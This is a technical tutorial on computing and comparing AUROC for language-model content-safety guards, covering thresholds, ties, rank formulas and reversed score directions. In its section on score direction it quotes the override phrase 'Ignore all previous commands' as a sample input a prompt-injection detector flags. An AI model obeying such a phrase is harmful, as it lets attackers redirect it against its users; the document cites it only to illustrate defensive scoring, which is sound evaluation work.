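# AUROC for LLM content-safety classifiers: computing it and comparing guards that report different kinds of confidence

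## Guards, scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a classifier's scores rank one class of items above another. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The name comes from radar engineers, who drew the first of these curves during the Second World War. People who test AI safety systems now use AUROC to evaluate guards, which are language models, or services built on them, that label a user's message to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe.

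Comparing two guards by AUROC is fairly simple if both report a probability that an item is unsafe. But many pairs of guards report different kinds of output. One may give a probability and the other a severity grade or only a one-word verdict, and then their AUROCs may not measure the same thing.

### What a guard receives and returns

In prompt classification, a guard receives the user's message and labels the request. In response classification, it receives the message and the chatbot's answer, and labels the answer. The two tasks need separate labels because a safe question can get an unsafe answer. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's guard of that name, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Some newer evaluations add another input. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, also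 requires a label for the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Llama Guard takes a list of harm categories as input along with the conversation, so what counts as unsafe depends partly on the list. It first outputs a single token (the unit of text that a language model produces), either "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it outputs the codes of the violated categories.

That word is the verdict, the guard's final label. It is usually based on an unsafe score, a number that rises as the guard judges an item more likely, or more strongly, unsafe. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues take this score from the probability of the first token. The threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a verdict. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for a guard against attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, shows all three as separate fields. In its sample output, the verdict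 is "flagged", the score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, the same item would have passed.

A guard's verdict doesn't always depend on its score alone. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library provides a common interface to many guards, and its page *OpenAI Moderation* describes a rule under which content fails if OpenAI's service flags it or if the highest score in any harm category exceeds the library's own threshold. An item that scores below the threshold, say 0.3, still fails if OpenAI flagged it, so rebuilding the verdicts from the scores alone would get that item wrong.

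### Nine items and one threshold

The positive class here is always the items whose reference label is unsafe, just as the positive cases for a medical test are the patients who have the disease. A true positive is an unsafe item that the guard flags, and a false positive is a safe item that it flags.

Take a made-up Guard A and nine items. Guard A gives the four unsafe items scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five safe items scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. It flags every item whose score is at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the count comes out like this:

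| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items (4) | 3 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Safe items (5) | 1 false positive | 4 true negatives |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, here 3/4 (0.75). The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, here 1/5 (0.20). The two rates at one threshold make up an operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term in this sense for guards whose threshold stays fixed while developers update the underlying model. It counts such a guard as damaged if the update changes its false positives by a factor of two or more in either direction.

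Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, again 3/4 here. Unlike the two rates, it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of guards on public datasets, reports that roughly 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, are toxic. Among 1,000 prompts with that mix, Guard A would make about 53 correct flags and 186 false ones at the same two rates, and its precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.22.

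F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It too describes a single operating point. Guard A's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.75.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. Like precision, it depends on the share of positives in the dataset. Average precision is a standard way to compute this area, and *PsychoPass* (2026) points out that a classifier that gives every item the same score gets an average precision equal to the share of positives. That would be about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest (200 unsafe prompts out of 450), another dataset in the Artificial Analysis comparison.

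Recall at 1% FPR is the share of unsafe items that a guard catches when its threshold is strict enough to flag at most 1% of safe items. With only five safe items, the guard can't flag any of them, so Guard A's threshold must be above 0.70 and its recall is 0.50. Real guards can lose much more recall at such a strict threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to classify safety after writing out its reasoning. Averaged over nine test sets, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items and flagged 15.3% of safe ones at the default threshold of 0.5, but it caught only 13.8% of unsafe items at 1% FPR. They argue that recall at 1% FPR is the figure that matters in a live service, since a guard that blocks a tenth of harmless queries drives users away.

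Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the verdicts that a guard gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the N verdicts into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

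In this formula, confidence means confidence in the verdict, whether that is "safe" or "unsafe". If Guard A's scores are probabilities of "unsafe", an item that passes with a score of 0.30 has a "safe" verdict with 0.70 confidence. With ten equal bins, Guard A's ECE is about 0.26, though with only nine items this figure is mostly noise.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports ECE for nine guards. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and the paper treats anything above 10% as poor. On prompts that attackers had rewritten to get past safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. So a guard can give mostly correct verdicts while its probabilities are far off.

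### Moving the threshold

The threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary. The ROC curve plots Guard A's operating points as the threshold drops past each score in turn, starting from a threshold so high that the guard flags nothing.

| Threshold | Newly flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | one unsafe | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | one unsafe | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
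| 0.70 | one safe | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | one unsafe | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | one safe | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | one unsafe, one safe | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | one safe | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | one safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Each row is a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. Joining the points gives the curve:

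```
true positive rate
1.00 |                 o-----o-----o
     |              /
0.75 |     o-----o
     |     |
0.50 o-----o
     |
0.25 o
     |
0.00 o-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+
     0    0.2   0.4   0.6   0.8   1.0
                 false positive rate
```

Each of the four unsafe items moves the curve up by a quarter, and each of the five safe items moves it right by a fifth. The slanted stretch comes from the tie at 0.30, where an unsafe and a safe item share a score, so no threshold can flag one without the other. If a guard ranked every unsafe item above every safe one, its curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across. With random scores, the curve would stay near the diagonal from bottom left to top right. AUROC is the area under the curve.

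The plot does not show the threshold values. Any threshold above 0.40 and up to 0.60 produces the same point, and the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all nine of Guard A's scores would not change the curve. But a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing, because the top score would be 0.475, and the F1 at that threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.

### Why evaluators want a measure without a threshold

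Guards come with cut-offs that have little to do with one another. OpenAI's sample configuration for jailbreak detection uses 0.7, though the developer has to choose the value. The any-guardrail wrapper for OpenAI's moderation service defaults to 0.5, a value set by the library, not OpenAI. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* gives a severity level instead of a probability for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with "Medium" as the default cut-off for text models on Azure. An older Microsoft page, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, explains that this setting filters both medium- and high-severity content.

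Sometimes the evaluator has to pick the cut-off. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, so the evaluator must decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) scored it both ways on 665 Taiwanese prompts. Counting "controversial" as unsafe gave the same model a higher F1 but about three times the false positive rate.

None of these defaults is inherently right. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter" and considers 0.5 appropriate when the classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error cost about the same. In most chatbot traffic, the classes are far from equally common, if ToxicChat's 7% is representative.

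A single F1 score therefore depends on both how well the guard ranks items and which cut-off is used. Guard A has an F1 of 0.75 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.57 at a cut-off of 0.7. If another guard had an F1 of 0.65 at its default cut-off, which guard scored higher would depend on which of these cut-offs the evaluator used for Guard A.

*Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports a model with an AUROC of 0.940 but a macro F1 (the F1 averaged over both classes) of only 0.385 at the default threshold of 0.5. Using a threshold chosen on validation data raised the macro F1 to 0.867. Another model in the study had an AUROC of 0.786 but made no positive predictions at 0.5.

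AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold can move in opposite directions. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), adding retrieval to a moderation model called Laya raised its AUROC from 0.658 to 0.723 through one interface, but lowered its accuracy at the fixed threshold from 62.2% to 50.5%. Through the other interface, both figures improved. A reader who saw only the accuracies would conclude that retrieval hurt the model through one interface and helped it through the other, although it improved the ranking through both.

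One remedy is to keep F1 but compare only scores whose thresholds were chosen the same way. *CLSGen* (2026), a paper on training language models to classify, reports F1 both at a threshold of 0.5 and at the best threshold found on separate development data. The any-guardrail project's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats these as different measures, and its software blocks them from appearing in the same column. This prevents false comparisons, but it doesn't help much when the published scores for two guards use thresholds chosen in different ways. AUROC avoids the problem because it uses every threshold.

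AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed guard runs at only one. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) distinguish how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it works in deployment, where it must allow or block each prompt within a false-positive budget. They warn that a poorly calibrated detector may rank attacks correctly on average and still score many of them below a conservative threshold.

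*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, quantifies the difference between the two views by comparing two classifiers with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. In its hypothetical example, a team sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive. If the team can review 20,000 cases, the classifier with the higher AUROC finds more of the positives, 1,351 against 1,287. If it can review only 5,000, the classifier with the lower AUROC finds more, 603 against 562. The calculation is only an illustration, but this kind of reversal can happen whenever two ROC curves cross.

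## Computing the area from ranks, including ties

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. You can therefore compute it by comparing every unsafe item with every safe one, without drawing the curve.

### Counting pairs

Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the scores of the $m$ unsafe items and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the scores of the $n$ safe ones. AUROC is the average credit over all $mn$ pairs:

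$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\psi(u_i, s_j), \qquad \psi(u,s) = \begin{cases} 1 & u > s \\ \tfrac12 & u = s \\ 0 & u < s \end{cases}$$

Guard A has four unsafe and five safe items, which makes 20 pairs.

| Score of the unsafe item | Safe items below it | Safe items tied with it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

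The credits add up to 16.5, so the AUROC is 16.5/20, or 0.825. The other 3.5 credits are lost because the safe item at 0.70 outscores two unsafe items, the safe item at 0.40 outscores one, and one pair ties at 0.30.

### Ranks and trapezoids

A test set with 10,000 items of each class has 100 million pairs. The Mann-Whitney formula gets the same result from a single sort. It comes from a statistical test of whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. Rank all the items together, starting from 1 for the lowest score, and give tied items the average of the ranks they occupy. If $R$ is the sum of the unsafe items' ranks, then

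$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - m(m+1)/2}{mn}$$

Guard A's two items at 0.30, one of which is unsafe, occupy ranks 3 and 4, so each gets rank 3.5. The other three unsafe items have ranks 6, 8 and 9. The unsafe items' ranks sum to $R$ = 26.5, and subtracting 4 × 5/2 = 10 leaves 16.5 again.

The subtraction removes the comparisons of unsafe items with one another. An item's rank is 1, plus the number of items below it, plus half the number of other items tied with it. For an unsafe item, the safe items counted this way add up to its pair credit. Each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of unsafe items also adds 1 to $R$, whichever of the two is higher, and the initial 1s add $m$. The total to subtract is therefore $m(m+1)/2$.

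The trapezoid rule works from the curve instead. It cuts the area into vertical strips and multiplies each strip's width by its average height. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the false and true positive rates at the $k$-th point, the area is

$$\sum_k (x_k - x_{k-1})\,\frac{y_k + y_{k-1}}{2}$$

The area under Guard A's curve divides into five strips of width 0.2, with average heights of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.825.

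To see why this always matches the pair count, take one score that $a$ unsafe and $b$ safe items share, and let $h$ be the number of unsafe items above it. When the threshold drops past that score, the curve moves right by $b/n$ and rises from $h/m$ to $(h+a)/m$. The area of the strip is

$$\frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{h + a/2}{m} = \frac{hb + ab/2}{mn}$$

The term $hb$ is the number of pairs in which an unsafe item outscores one of these safe items, and $ab/2$ counts each tied pair as half. Adding up the strips for all the scores gives the pair-counting formula. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) credits this result to a 1975 paper by Donald Bamber.

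### Code and library functions

The pair count translates directly into code:

```
auroc(labels, scores):            # label 1 = unsafe, 0 = safe
    U = scores where label is 1
    S = scores where label is 0
    if U is empty or S is empty: return undefined
    credit = 0
    for each u in U:
        for each s in S:
            if u > s:  credit = credit + 1
            if u == s: credit = credit + 0.5
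    return credit / (size of U * size of S)
```

The check for an empty list is needed because a test set with only one class has no pairs, so the formula becomes 0/0. The ROC curve is also undefined, since one of its two rates would be a share of zero items. In the Stack Overflow question *sklearn auc valueerror only one class present in y true*, a user got an error from scikit-learn, a Python library, for this reason. The user had 29 labels, some with a single instance, so a test split could easily contain no positives for one of them. An evaluator who computes AUROC separately for each harm category can hit the same error. A test set containing only attacks has no AUROC until someone adds safe prompts, and the result then depends on which safe prompts they add.

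The scikit-learn function `sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score` takes the reference labels as `y_true` and the scores as `y_score`. With two classes, according to the documentation, the scores must be for "the class with the greater label". If unsafe is labeled 1 and safe is labeled 0, the scores must be for unsafe. Scores that run the other way would give one minus the correct area.

Two optional arguments change what the function computes. `sample_weight` weights some items more heavily than others. `max_fpr` restricts the area to low false positive rates and rescales it so that random scores still get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. With `max_fpr=0.2`, Guard A's result would be about 0.72 instead of 0.825, so partial and full areas shouldn't go in the same column.

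In TorchMetrics, a library from Lightning AI, the scores are named `preds`, the labels are named `target`, and 1 is always the positive class. If any score is outside the range 0 to 1, the library treats the scores as log-odds and converts them to probabilities. In principle this conversion can't change the AUROC.

### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(u) > g(s)$ exactly when $u > s$, and $g(u) = g(s)$ exactly when $u = s$. Applying $g$ to every score therefore leaves each pair's credit (1, ½ or 0) and the AUROC unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the properties that made the measure popular.

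It settles one choice about token scores, which evaluators compute from the probabilities of the label tokens. Suppose a guard gives the token "unsafe" a probability of $p_u$ and the token "safe" a probability of $p_s$. An evaluator can normalize the two so that they add up to 1, or take the log-odds:

$$p = \frac{p_u}{p_u + p_s}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p_u}{p_s} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds $\ell$ rises strictly with $p$, so scoring by either one gives the same AUROC. If Guard A's scores are normalized probabilities, its top score of 0.95 becomes log-odds of 2.94, the two tied scores of 0.30 both become −0.85, and the area is still 0.825.

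The raw probability $p_u$ can rank items differently from the normalized probability, because the model may also put some probability on other tokens. Suppose one item has $p_u$ = 0.50 and $p_s$ = 0.10, and another has $p_u$ = 0.60 and $p_s$ = 0.40. The second item ranks higher by raw probability, but the first ranks higher after normalization, with 0.83 against 0.60.

Invariance also means that AUROC can't detect poor calibration, since a strictly increasing function can change every probability without changing their order. But invariance requires applying the same function to every item. If an evaluator rescales each harm category separately, the order within each category stays the same, but the order of items from different categories may change.

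### Rounding and saturation

Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, so it isn't strictly increasing and the proof doesn't cover it. Scores of 0.996 and 0.999 both become 1.00 at two decimal places. If one item is unsafe and the other safe, their pair now gets half a credit, whichever score was higher before rounding.

Computer arithmetic can also create ties by accident. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, which turns log-odds into a probability, is strictly increasing in theory. But 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent the values just below 1, so any log-odds above about 17 come out as exactly 1. A bug report about TorchMetrics, zbingsong (2024), in *[Bug] torchmetrics.functional.classification.binary_auroc gives wrong results when logits are large*, gives an example with log-odds of about 98 to 100, where every score becomes 1 and every pair is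 therefore tied. The AUROC function returned 0.5, which the report attributes to the precision of the sigmoid.

Switching to 64-bit numbers would raise the limit only to about 37, still too low for scores near 98. A safer fix is to replace each log-odds value with its rank divided by the number of items. This keeps the order of the items and puts every score between 0 and 1, so the library won't convert them.

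Some functions merge scores by design. PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.functional.binary_binned_auroc* uses 200 thresholds by default instead of one for each distinct score. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, they are about 0.005 apart, so 0.996 and 0.999 would again count as equal. This matters little when scores are spread across the range, but it could matter a lot for a guard that scores most items very close to 0 or 1.

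### What coarser scores do to the area

Ties also appear when a guard reports a few grades instead of a fine-grained score. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* describes similar ties in ecological models that predict where a species lives. They arise when the model outputs ordered grades, or when researchers sort continuous scores into categories afterwards.

It is possible to work out exactly how much a merge changes the area. Suppose it gives one shared score to a group of $a$ unsafe and $b$ safe items, and let $w$ be the AUROC within that group before the merge. The group's $ab$ pairs had a total credit of $w\,ab$ and now have $ab/2$, so

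$$\text{change in AUROC} = \frac{(\tfrac12 - w)\,ab}{mn}$$

The area falls if the lost ordering was better than chance ($w$ above ½) and rises if it was worse.

Grouping scores into bands can raise the AUROC without adding any information about the items. Suppose Guard A's scores are grouped into four equal-width bands: up to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.50, 0.50 to 0.75, and above 0.75. The unsafe item at 0.60 now ties with the safe one at 0.70, and the unsafe item at 0.30 ties with the safe one at 0.40. Guard A had ordered both pairs wrongly, so each tie adds half a credit. The total credit rises from 16.5 to 17.5, and the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.875.

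With larger test sets and a reasonably good guard, AUROC seems much more likely to fall, because most of the ordering lost to ties will have been better than chance. But a coarse score doesn't always lower AUROC, so adding a fixed amount can't correct for it.

### When only the verdict is left

The coarsest possible score is the bare verdict, with 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. A random unsafe item outscores a random safe one only if the guard flags the first and passes the second, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie if the guard flags both or passes both. With half credit for ties,

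$$\text{AUROC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac12\bigl[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\bigr] = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

When a guard has a single operating point, the area equals its balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. On the plot, it is the area under two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to the operating point and the other from there to the top right corner.

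At a threshold of 0.5, Guard A's verdict-only AUROC is (0.75 + 0.80)/2 = 0.775, compared with 0.825 from the full scores, even though every decision is the same. The difference comes from pairs in which both items get the same verdict. The credit falls from 2 to 1.5 for the 3 pairs of flagged items and from 2.5 to 2 for the 4 pairs of passed items. The total loss is 1 credit over 20 pairs, or 0.05.

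An AUROC computed from verdicts also depends on the threshold, which AUROC is meant to avoid. With a threshold of 0.7, the verdicts from the same scores would have an AUROC of only 0.65.

Library functions may not warn you when they are given 0s and 1s in place of scores. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, passed such values to scikit-learn, which returned an area as usual.

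### Whether a single point should have an area

Not everyone accepts that area. Tom Fawcett's *An Introduction to ROC Analysis* (2006), a standard reference, describes three ways to handle ties. The pessimistic way treats every tied pair as wrongly ordered, the optimistic way treats them all as correctly ordered, and the usual way averages the two. For Guard A's verdicts, these give areas of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.775. Fawcett defends the average as the classifier's expected performance when nothing else is known about the order.

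Muschelli, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins, prefers the pessimistic version for predictors that really have only a few values. His main complaint is that the straight lines suggest a user could choose among many combinations of the two error rates, when a yes-or-no test has only one. He adds that if someone made the test by thresholding a continuous score, its operating point is one point on a curve the reader can't see, and the straight lines don't recover that curve.

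One answer to the first complaint is that a team could reach any point on those lines, on average, by adding some randomness. If it kept Guard A's flags and also blocked half of the passed items at random, the expected true positive rate would be 0.875 and the expected false positive rate 0.60, which is halfway along the second line. Muschelli's practical point still holds, because few teams would want to run a guard like that.

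In his main example, the test correctly flags 50 of 85 positives and passes 52 of 84 negatives. The area is 0.604 if ties count as half and 0.364 if they count as zero. Most of the software he tried reported 0.604, including scikit-learn, SAS and four R packages. Stata's `roctab` command also counted ties as half, but its `rocreg` command gave 0.364. One of the R packages, fbroc, reported 0.604 but by default plotted a curve whose area would be 0.364.

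The lower figure is also misleading. Muschelli's test flags 59% of positives and 38% of negatives, so it is clearly better than guessing, but an area of 0.364 would normally mean that it is worse. A coin flip would get 0.25 under the pessimistic rule. Muschelli accepts that this rule can give areas below 0.5 and may lose the connection with the rank-sum test.

Muschelli also compares this test with a four-grade test that has almost the same area under the usual rule. He finds this counterintuitive, since four grades offer more thresholds than two. But in his table the extra grades carry almost no information about the order. Within the two lower grades, a positive case gets credit against a negative one 49.8% of the time, and within the two upper grades 50.2%. Combining each pair therefore hardly changes the area, as the merging formula predicts. The usual rule seems right here as a measure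 of how well a test ranks cases. Muschelli is asking a slightly different question, about how many real choices the test gives its user.

Mbizvo and Larner (2021), in *ROC plot and AUC with binary classifiers*, examined the issue using data from a clinic for cognitive disorders in Liverpool. One test scores patients from 0 to 30, and another sorts them into four levels of dementia risk. When they reduced each test to a yes or no, its area fell. They therefore worry that the one-point area is too low, while Muschelli worries that it is too high. These concerns are compatible because the area is too low as an estimate of how well the original score ranked patients, but may look too high to someone who wants credit only for cases that the verdict separates.

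They also tried to recover the missing curve from the odds ratio, which is the odds that the test flags a positive case divided by the odds that it flags a negative one. The method assumes a smooth, symmetrical curve with the same odds ratio at every point:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{D}{(D-1)^2}\bigl[(D-1) - \ln D\bigr]$$

This gave higher areas than the rank-based method for every test in the study. Guard A's verdicts have an odds ratio $D$ of 12, which gives an area of 0.84, slightly above the 0.825 from its real scores. The estimate happens to be close here, but it depends heavily on the assumed shape, which can't be checked from verdicts alone.

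Mbizvo and Larner conclude that researchers should use one-point areas only to compare methods within a study, not against outside results or general standards. To compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no test, Muschelli suggests choosing the best threshold for the score and comparing the error rates there. Both recommendations fit guards well. Half credit for ties is the sensible convention because it keeps 0.5 as the value for guessing. But a verdict-only AUROC contains less information than the two rates used to calculate it, so an evaluator who reports it should report those rates too.

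### The share of unsafe items

AUROC doesn't depend on how common unsafe items are, because adding items of either class leaves the true positive and false positive rates unchanged as long as the new items resemble the old ones. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a report on tests of genetic prediction methods, describes this insensitivity to class balance as a useful property of AUROC.

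AUPRC does change with the share of unsafe items. Suppose the test set has ten copies of each of Guard A's five safe items, making 50, and the same four unsafe ones. The unsafe share drops from 44% to 7%, close to the shares in XSTest and ToxicChat.

| | 4 unsafe, 5 safe | 4 unsafe, 50 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pair credit | 16.5 of 20 | 165 of 200 |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Precision when the threshold reaches 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
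| at 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| at 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| at 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| AUPRC (average precision) | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Average precision here is the mean of the four precision values, because each threshold adds one of the four unsafe items. The one safe item at 0.70 is now ten, and all ten are false positives at every threshold of 0.70 or lower. Someone comparing AUPRCs from two datasets could easily mistake a drop like this for a worse guard.

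For the same reason, AUPRC may be closer to what a team notices in live traffic, where unsafe items are rare and reviewers must check every flag. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* argues for it on imbalanced data. But AUROC stays constant in the table because the extra safe items are exact copies. Real datasets with different shares of unsafe items usually contain different kinds of prompts too, and AUROC will fall if the safe ones are harder to tell from the unsafe ones.

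Ties also complicate AUPRC. Straight lines between points are correct for a ROC curve, but precision doesn't change linearly with recall, so straight lines give the wrong area under a precision-recall curve. For Guard A's bare verdicts on the original nine items, average precision is 0.67, the correctly curved line gives 0.70 and straight lines give 0.71. *Precrec*, which presents an R package for these calculations, finds only small differences in general, but notes that the curved version can matter when a dataset is heavily imbalanced or has many tied scores, and guard test sets can easily have both.

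## Why the score must rise with the unsafe class

The pair count gives credit when the unsafe item of a pair has the higher score, so it works only with an unsafe score. Some guards instead report how safe an item is, which reverses the ranking and can be fixed by changing the sign of the score. Others report verdict confidence, which is the guard's confidence in its own label. Changing the sign doesn't fix this, because verdict confidence can be high for either a "safe" or an "unsafe" label. AUROC functions generally accept any of these numbers without a warning.

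### Scores that measure safety

Suppose Guard A gave the probability that each item is safe. The unsafe item that scored 0.95 would score 0.05, and every pair that Guard A had ordered correctly would count as wrong. The credit would fall from 16.5 to 3.5 out of 20, and the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.175.

These two areas add up to 1. Reversing any guard's scores turns an area of A into 1 − A, because it swaps wins with losses and leaves ties unchanged. The evaluator can undo the reversal by replacing each score s with −s, 1 − s or 100 − s, depending on the scale. All three give the same area because the area depends only on the order of the scores.

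A score's name doesn't reliably show whether higher values mean more risk. Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* documents a score from 1 to 99 for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. Lower scores mean more risk, and a score below 20 means that an attack is very likely. Cloud APIM's *Prompt injection* documents an injection score from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more risk. By default it blocks messages at 90 or above, and in its examples "What is the meaning of life?" gets 0 and "Ignore all previous commands" gets 95.

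Cloudflare also uses the value 100 for requests it did not score. An evaluator who changed the sign of the whole column would rank these requests as the safest in the test. It's better to remove them first and report how many there were.

Systems that use a language model as a judge often set a pass mark, so lower scores are worse. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes judges that score content from 0 to 100 and block it below a threshold, by default between 70 and 75. Negating the score makes it rise as content gets worse, but the score also covers things other than safety. For a chatbot's answer, harmlessness has a weight of 50, following instructions 30 and relevance 20. If the total is a weighted average, as these weights suggest, a harmless answer that ignores both the instructions and the question could score 50, the same as a harmful answer that follows the instructions and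 is relevant.

Cleanlab lets developers choose whether scores below or above the threshold count as unsafe, with "below" as the default. Two guards built with the same Cleanlab product can therefore have scores that run in opposite directions.

### Reversals in code

Bare verdicts can be reversed too. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* documents the code that reads guards' answers in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding guards to chatbots. The function `is_content_safe` normally treats "yes" as unsafe, because the usual prompt asks whether the system should block the content. In the toolkit's fact-checking prompt, "yes" means the content is safe, so the toolkit inverts the result. The page is inconsistent about the function's output: `True` means unsafe in its explanation of the fact-checking case, but safe in its description of the return value. An evaluator converting these values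 to 1s and 0s would have to run the function to find out which meaning is correct.

A similar mistake can happen in Pydantic's Python library for building AI agents, where guards return `True` to allow content and `False` to block it. If a guard returns the text "unsafe" instead, Python treats it as true, like any other non-empty text, and the content goes through. The library now issues a warning when this happens, and a future release will raise an error.

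With a conventional classifier, the danger is reading the wrong column of its output. The any-guardrail page *Harm Guard* describes a wrapper that reads the column labeled "unsafe", or the second column if the model has no label names. Reading the second column of a model that has "unsafe" in the first would reverse the scores.

### When safe is the positive class

An AUROC definition that looks reversed can still be correct. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a safe score exceeds an unsafe one. The researchers were testing a tool that scores whole chatbots from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behavior, by comparing ordinary models with copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. Because both the positive class and the score direction are switched, the area is the same as it would be if unsafe were the positive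 class and the score rose with unsafe behavior. The AUROCs, between 0.89 and 1.00 for the judge models the researchers considered reliable, can therefore be read in the usual way.

Applying the same formula to an unsafe score would give one minus the correct area. Gautam and colleagues also tested Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, using its grade for "concerning" behavior, which is higher for the models that no longer refuse. The formula would therefore give areas close to 0, but they report areas of at least 0.99, so they must have reversed the direction for this part of the analysis. That is sensible, but anyone copying the formula into their own code would need to know about the reversal.

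### Scores that measure confidence in the verdict

Now suppose Guard A reports its verdict and the probability of that verdict. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the original unsafe score.

| Reference label | Unsafe score p | Verdict at 0.5 | Verdict confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 0.95 | unsafe | 0.95 |
| unsafe | 0.80 | unsafe | 0.80 |
| unsafe | 0.60 | unsafe | 0.60 |
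| unsafe | 0.30 | safe | 0.70 |
| safe | 0.70 | unsafe | 0.70 |
| safe | 0.40 | safe | 0.60 |
| safe | 0.30 | safe | 0.70 |
| safe | 0.10 | safe | 0.90 |
| safe | 0.05 | safe | 0.95 |

Counting pairs with the scores in the last column gives the four unsafe items credits of 4.5, 3, 0.5 and 2. The total is 10 out of 20, so the AUROC is 0.50. Changing the sign of the scores gives 1 − 0.50, which is also 0.50.

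The most dangerous item and the most harmless one now have the same score, because Guard A reports the same confidence in both verdicts. Without the verdicts, nobody could tell which item had a p of 0.95 and which had 0.05.

The value of 0.50 is a coincidence of these nine items. Verdict confidence can produce any area, even when p ranks every unsafe item above every safe one. Suppose two safe items have p = 0.10 and 0.05. If two unsafe items have p = 0.99 and 0.98, verdict confidence is higher for the unsafe items and the area is 1. If the unsafe items have p = 0.80 and 0.70 instead, verdict confidence is higher for the safe items and the area is 0. Because this mistake can also produce a high AUROC, it is harder to notice than a reversal.

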